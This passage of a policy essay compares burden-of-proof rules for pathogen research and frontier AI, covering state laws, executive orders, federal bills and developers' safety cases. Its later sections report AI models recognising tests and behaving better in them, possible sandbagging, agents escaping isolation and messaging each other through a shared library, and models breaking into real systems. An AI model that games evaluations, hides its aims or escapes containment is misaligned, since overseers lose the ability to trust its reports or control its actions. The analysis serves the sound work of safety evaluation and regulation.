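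3. A single independent body reviews the plan for the whole government and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
4. The funding agency decides.

The researcher bears the burden of proof throughout, and the project gets no funding during the review. A researcher whose project unexpectedly comes under the rules must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern, which partly addresses the earlier problem that no one checked the projects NIH did not refer.

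The policy is less clear about what the researcher must prove. The review is meant to establish that a project is outside the ban, and the policy says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance". Yet a footnote to the definition says that if research will help develop medical treatments, reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. One reviewer could read the policy as a flat prohibition and another as a balancing test. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said in the report on 虎嗅网 that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict.

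Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said in the same report that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said that stopping such broadly defined categories of research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The tuberculosis projects support this objection. Drug resistance is a normal subject of tuberculosis research, and a researcher who could face a five-year funding ban for misjudging a vague definition may choose another topic.

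The case for strict review before the work begins is still strong. A pandemic is irreversible, most of the people at risk have no say in the experiment, and neither a laboratory nor its insurer could compensate them. But this argument applies to few experiments, and it weakens as the definition of dangerous research widens. A narrow definition may miss dangerous projects. The 2017 framework relied on funding agencies to recognise them, and the agencies found four. Screening broadly and clearing harmless projects quickly might catch more dangerous ones without too great a burden, but the review body would need enough staff and clear criteria.

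In early December 2026 that body does not appear to exist, although the policy called for it by mid-October. The policy sets deadlines of both 120 days (mid-November 2026) and 180 days (mid-January 2027) for agencies' detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still told researchers to watch for NIH's guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the projects it flagged in 2025 will stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place. Researchers on those projects carry the burden of proof but have nobody to present their evidence to.

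The 2025 order also called for new rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. In November 2026, NIH told the researchers it funds that from July 2027 they must buy only from suppliers that follow those rules. Separately, NIH has proposed replacing its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which date from 1976, with a policy covering a wider range of biological hazards.

Privately funded work remains largely outside the ban. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report privately funded work each year if it is, or could be, dangerous gain-of-function research, but the government acknowledges that stopping such research everywhere would take a new law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate that September, would also work through federal grants, by creating a permanent independent board to approve funding for high-risk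 research.

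## 2023 to 2026: who has to show that a frontier AI model is safe

The U.S. government controls dangerous pathogen research mainly through its power to withhold grants, which gives it little control over frontier AI companies because they pay for their own models. As of early December 2026, no American law requires a company to convince anyone that a model is safe before releasing it. Three states have passed laws that make the largest developers disclose how they manage the risks. Congress is considering bills that would let the government stop a model, and much of the debate is about how much the government would have to prove first.

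### The proposals of 2023

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI famous, many people wanted something like drug approval for it. Even OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, called for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued that general-purpose models resemble new drugs and medical devices because their effects are hard to predict and the developer knows far more about them than any regulator. It proposed that developers of high-risk models should have to present evidence at set stages, and that a regulator could hold a model back until satisfied. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues also argued that developers should carry the burden of proof.

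Others objected that this could stop the research needed to show that a model is safe. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, hosted a debate on whether to pause AI development. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would slow safety research, because safety researchers learn by working with capable models, and that it would push development towards less cautious countries. Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could become indefinite. Belrose's first point is a strong objection to a ban on training new models but a much weaker one to a ban on releasing them, since a company can study an unreleased model for as long as it likes.

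President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This was only a burden of production, since developers did not have to prove that their models were safe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### SB 1047 and the change of one word

California came closest to putting a heavier burden on developers. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

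For much of that summer, the bill required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission had used the same phrase for reactors. In August, after objections from AI companies, legislators replaced that requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care".

Suppose a developer runs every known test and still cannot tell whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Under the first wording, it could not release the model because it would lack the assurance. Under the second, the missing evidence would not automatically count against the developer, which might be able to release the model if a careful company in its position would have done the same.

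For the final bill, the answers to the five questions were these:

1. *Who must show something?* The developer had to write a safety plan and later hire an auditor, but the state's attorney general had to prove any violation in court.
2. *What must they show?* That the developer had failed to take reasonable care, or had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
3. *How convincingly?* More likely than not, as in other civil cases.
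4. *With what evidence?* Mostly the developer's own plan and test results, plus the auditor's reports.
5. *What is allowed meanwhile?* Release, without anyone's approval.

So even this bill, which much of the industry opposed as a threat to innovation, relied on enforcement after the fact. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security".

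### Disclosure without approval

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union already had one that goes further.

| Law | What the largest developers must produce | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
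| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments, model tests, safeguards and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

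The state laws put the burden of production on developers and leave the burden of persuasion with the state. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to publish a framework, making false statements about it or breaking it. But the company writes the framework, so it largely sets its own standard. The law resembles the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which allowed companies to sell lethal medicines if the labels were accurate. SB 53 also encourages developers to write vague frameworks, since violations of precise ones are easier to prove. The Illinois audits should make it harder for companies to ignore their frameworks, though it is easier to check whether a company follows its framework than whether the framework is good enough.

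In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the final law closer to California's.

The EU Act reverses the burden of proof in a small way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission and can try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission may reject arguments that lack sufficient support. A model with systemic risk can still go on sale without approval. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised to send the Commission a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

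If the Commission is not convinced, it can demand more safeguards and, as a last resort, restrict or recall the model, but it must first evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules apply to the newest models first.

### An "FDA for AI"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong abilities to find and exploit software flaws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, but took them up after the announcement.

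In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that new models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, that meant premarket approval, with the burden of proof on the developer. Other officials quickly backed away from the idea. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), the White House chief of staff played down the remark, and officials then drafted a voluntary executive order. The order would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, and it included a clause specifying that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

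Some of Trump's allies thought even this went too far. He was due to sign the order on 21 May, and executives had invitations to the ceremony. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, each spoke with him beforehand. Trump postponed the signing that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

He signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, or Executive Order 14409, works as follows:

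1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies.
3. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. They may also work with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

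The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so it places no burden of persuasion on anyone. The government does some of the testing, but the order gives it no power to stop a release based on the results. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a bioweapon might not qualify.

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They produced one that month but did not publish it. Companies may face a heavier burden in practice than on paper. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also describes informal blocking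 and gives Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) says that the episode damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

If these accounts are right, developers have to satisfy officials without knowing what they must show or how strong their evidence must be. Görgen contrasts this with the FDA, whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. Intelligence agencies keep their evaluations secret, and their job is to protect national security rather than users in other countries.

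### Who would have to persuade whom

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a statute. The leading proposals would let the government intervene when a model looks dangerous, but none would require a developer to get approval before every release. They differ over who makes the first decision and who then has to go to court.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Who must persuade whom | While they argue |
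|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary must justify the order at a departmental hearing, and the company must then show a court that it was unlawful | The model stays blocked |
| Senate draft, September | The government | The company must challenge the decision in court | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal court | The Commerce Department must convince the court | The model stays available |

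The Senate draft is the least developed. John Thune, the majority leader, has been negotiating it with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. That would give developers a burden of production whenever the Secretary asked. By mid-September, senators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and nobody had published a text.

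### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

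If such a risk is "present or impending", the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the following steps:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and suspends or restricts the model. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. **Hearing.** The company has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence supports the order".
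3. **Final order.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. **Court.** The company can then sue, but a judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Suing does not suspend the order.

The burden on the Secretary is lighter than it sounds, because the bill does not define adequate evidence and lets the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, decide whether there is enough. Courts can hear only constitutional claims during the provisional order, so a company could lose 45 days of sales to a mistake. But every order expires, so the company benefits if the Secretary does nothing. A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

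Except in emergencies, the largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether, given the company's safeguards, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the balancing test for pesticides, and it may be too permissive for catastrophes. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would seem to pass, although few people would knowingly accept that gamble.

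The verifier would report every six months and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because experts could update their methods without a new law. He also expects verifiers to compete on quality, since the department could revoke their licences. But each company would choose its own verifier, as pesticide makers chose their own laboratories, and might prefer a lenient one.

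The bill would also block new state requirements on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such requirements. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal law must replace state rules because differing rules are costly and confusing. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI and other groups asked Congress to let states go further and to have the government, rather than the companies, set the safety standards.

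### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its definition of catastrophe was similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but it did not let the Commerce Department issue an order itself. The department would have to petition a federal court and make the case that the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model.

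The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical judgement, so this change would matter most when experts disagreed about what a model could do. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

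The government might also have trouble getting evidence. Developers could pay their evaluators, who would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model. Hashim still found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

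Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics that weekend. He said that courts should apply a "meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the standard could not be so high that nobody used the power when it was needed. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace dangers and chemicals. He said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws and was open to discussing the burden of proof and the risk thresholds. He added that the draft left out some newer ideas because the company was still working out whether they could become policy. These included ideas from a recent essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on pacing frontier development.

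Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue its case afterwards. He also pointed out that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. Görgen notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Hashim describes it as the target of a capricious executive branch. But a law can guard against abuse with short deadlines, written reasons and quick review by a court, without making the government win its case before it can act. Denying the government deference as well seems hard to justify when a few weeks' delay could cause irreversible harm, particularly since courts have so often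 rejected regulators' evidence on chemicals.

### The November proposals

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July text is therefore still the latest complete public version.

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. Maloy says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use of their systems. Her standard seems to put the burden of proof on the developer,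 but an emergency power usually requires the government to identify the danger. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

An earlier bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped during a cyber incident, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

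### The case against prior approval

All these proposals stop short of what Hassett described, for serious reasons. The most obvious is delay. A new drug may sell for decades, but a frontier model can be out of date within months, so a six-month review could use up most of its useful life. A model that is good at finding software flaws also helps defenders, and they would have to wait for it while attackers used whatever they already had.

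Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how well the review works. Suppose a review costs society $5 billion in delayed benefits, and a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of harm. If the review catches every dangerous model, it is worth the wait when the chance of danger is above 0.5%. If it catches only one in ten, the chance must be above 5%, because

0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $5 billion.

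Reviewers may not yet have tests good enough to justify delaying a model's release for long. OpenAI no longer makes licensing its main proposal. Its 2026 plan, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, would build on the state laws and on voluntary testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replied that the plan's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". That would be a bigger problem for a law that kept a model off the market until the model passed such evaluations than for a disclosure law.

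One reply is that the government could keep approval quick and limited by reviewing only the most capable models, giving itself 30 days and letting trusted defenders use the models in the meantime. A requirement to pass would also give companies a reason to pay for better tests. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on the authority meeting its deadlines, which EPA and the old Atomic Energy Commission often failed to do.

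Foreign competition makes delay look more dangerous. Sacks argued in May that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the United States should strengthen its defences rather than restrain its own companies. An American approval requirement would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that anyone could download. But this is a better argument for a short review than for no review. A 30-day check would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, and a company could keep developing its next model while it waited. The argument also holds only if releasing a dangerous American model would leave Americans safer than delaying it, which is doubtful if foreign attackers could use it too.

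Requiring approval could also protect the companies that are already ahead. They can afford lawyers and safety teams, whereas a new competitor might run out of money during the review. Few start-ups could afford an application as expensive as NuScale's for its small reactor. When OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, critics suspected that it wanted to keep out competitors.

Legislators can exempt small companies, but the exemption has to match the danger their models pose. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company faces the strictest checks only if it has both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it earned anything, and suggests that meeting either test should be enough. The bill also lets officials raise the threshold for computing power but not lower it, although better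 methods may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

### Free speech

The constitutional objection applies only to technologies that produce or consist of information. A rule that forbids speech until an official approves it is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a censorship board that wants to block a film must promptly go to court and bear the burden of proof, and that any restraint before the court's decision must be brief.

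If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that made developers prove safety before release would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court panel struck down the government's licence requirement for exporting encryption source code in 1999. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

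The reply is that a frontier model performs tasks as well as expressing ideas. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, mean little to a human reader. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted the code's function rather than the ideas it expressed. The following year, the Supreme Court held that permit systems unrelated to the content of speech do not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

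Courts can restrict even speech when the danger is great enough. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, which shows how hard such an order is to enforce.

A law about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack would therefore be easier to defend than one about what a model may say. A ban on models that explain dangerous biology would be harder to defend, because explaining is speech. Nobody can be sure where the Supreme Court would draw the line between action and speech for AI.

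The objection also affects the weaker bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the company has to sue, which does not fit *Freedman* well if that case applies. Anthropic's draft fits much better because it requires the government to go to court and prove its case. This fit is a better argument for the draft than the comparison with workplace dangers, but it holds only if judges come to see a frontier model as more like a film than a drug.

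## What evidence an AI developer could offer, and how far the earlier cases apply

All the proposals for stopping a dangerous AI model, including those that leave the burden of persuasion with the government, depend on somebody being able to find out how dangerous the model is. Drug companies, reactor operators and plant breeders each had an accepted way to assess the dangers of their products. AI developers have borrowed most of these methods, but none works as well on a frontier model as it did in its original field.

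### Methods borrowed from other fields

An uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, is the nearest thing to a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI on a harmless task that needs similar skills. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices took part in a trial based on laboratory techniques for making viruses. About 5% of those with AI completed the main steps, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. This was reassuring, but developers had released more capable models by the time the results came out. Later results seem to have been more worrying. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" when he defended the company's record (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

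An uplift trial measures average help well, but a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If none of 100 volunteers succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, about 30 of 1,000 malicious users would succeed. The trial also doesn't test what a model might do without a malicious user.

AI developers can leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, much as toxicologists divide a harmless dose in rats by 100 or more. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold of this kind for models that speed up AI research. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that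 those models had already crossed the threshold. A margin helps little if nobody can tell when a model has used it up. AI also has no equivalent of a dose, since nobody knows what dividing a test score by 100 would mean. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that dangerous capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic already relies partly on comparison with a familiar product, the method behind "substantial equivalence" for engineered crops. It cites its experience with earlier models as one reason for thinking that its newest models have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that the company did not intend. This is fair evidence if the models are similar. But a seed company wanted its soybean to match the old one in everything except a single trait, whereas an AI company releases a new model because it can do more. Small improvements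 also compound. If each of ten successive models is 20% better than the last at some dangerous task, the tenth is about six times as good as the model before the first, even though no single comparison looked alarming.

Probabilistic risk assessment is more promising for AI systems that work inside a company, because engineers can list the barriers between a misbehaving model and the outside world. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance that a model attempts something seriously harmful, a 1% chance that monitoring misses it and a 1% chance that the containment fails. If these are independent, the risk is one in a million. Now suppose that in 5% of attempts the model finds a flaw that defeats both barriers. The risk is then at least

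0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

OpenAI had a common-cause failure of this kind in July 2026. During a security test, its models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents that were supposed to be separated from one another exchanged messages through an internal software library. They also reached the internet through it, so one weak service undermined two barriers.

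A popular model builds up an operating record more easily than any other evidence, and that record sometimes has to make up for evidence that was missing before release. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence presented. It agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had emerged since the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The FDA's accelerated approvals also leave some of the proof until after a drug is on sale, but the company must commit to gathering it. An operating record also takes time to build, and by the time a frontier model has a long one, its developer is usually asking people to trust the next model.

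### Three million trials

To show by testing alone that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million representative trials without a failure. Unlike the reactor industry, an AI company can run that many tests. At a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were working instructions for a weapon.

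The harder requirement is that the trials be representative. Answers to three million ordinary questions are weak evidence of how a model will respond to a determined attacker who spends a month on one request. Testers also have to notice every failure, as Anthropic found when it searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but the company later discovered that the scan had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, so the results do not imply a failure rate of four in 481 million.

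This arithmetic fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which a rat in a toxicology study cannot do. Suppose the model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of three million clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials provides evidence of how it behaves in real use.

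Models can recognise many tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. The same year, Anthropic researchers partly suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The suppression experiment matters more than the recognition score, because a model could recognise a test without behaving differently.

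The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) raised the concern that test recognition had weakened Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic conceded in its August report that test recognition may be more common than it believes. Developers can reduce the problem by replaying real work as a test, as OpenAI does with records from its programming assistant. They can also monitor real use, but that evidence arrives after the risk has begun.

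A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as a test, in which case it may do harm that it would otherwise have avoided. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

### What developers now offer as proof

The simplest argument a developer can make is that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. If skilled testers try hard to get a model to design a pathogen and it cannot, its intentions and safeguards hardly matter. This argument holds only if the testers draw out the model's best performance, for example by giving it good tools and many attempts, and the model is not underperforming on purpose.

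This argument gets harder to make as models improve. In June 2026 METR tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended task. When the available tests are too easy to measure a model's limits, developers turn to less rigorous evidence. By February, Anthropic's models had reached the top of its capability tests for automated research, so the company's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticised the survey's size and wording and found that Anthropic had counted one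 missing answer as a "no".

Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to base its argument for safety on safeguards, such as classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests). Testers attack these safeguards and record how much effort it takes to get past them. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. Such tests are useful because they imitate real opponents, but they cover only the attacks somebody thought of and the safeguards that are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers' coverage, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Safeguards also do nothing if someone steals the model and runs it without them.

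A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators list the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, and that developers have to show their risks are below those limits. Its examples include limits of one in 100,000 each for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control. The paper gives no period for these limits, and one in 100,000 per year is much looser than one in 100,000 over a model's lifetime. No developer could show that it meets either limit from the observed frequency of catastrophes.

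The paper therefore calls for evidence from the model's internal workings and training, as well as from its behaviour. In one suggested test, developers must examine the internal workings of two models that behave identically and identify which one has learned to disobey when it thinks nobody is watching. This would directly address the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, but the paper acknowledges that such methods were too immature in 2024 to add much to an argument for safety.

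Anthropic's August 2026 report works much like a safety case, and its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. For the claim that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", the company gives four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. It judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Concluding "very unlikely" from all four is reasonable if they are largely independent. But a model that hid its aims well could weaken several of them at once, because the evidence on earlier models also comes partly from tests.

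### METR's reviews

The most detailed outside judgment of that argument is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that its July models posed a low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

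The burden of proof would decide the outcome here. Anthropic would lose on this evidence if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence, and a regulator would lose if it had to show that the risk was high. Under a "more likely than not" standard, Anthropic would probably win even if it carried the burden. The 1980 benzene case also depended on the burden of proof, although the evidence there was about a chemical that people had used for decades.

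In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the other evidence would have to improve at least as quickly to support the same conclusion.

The weight the reviews deserve depends on what METR could see and publish. The October review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company removed nothing and did not change their conclusions. In a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had far more access and could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October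 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence.

Anthropic has since tried to make the arrangement more demanding. In October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is hard to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But outside review has already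 turned up facts that internal review missed, since Anthropic discovered the records of the fourth break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

### Before and after release

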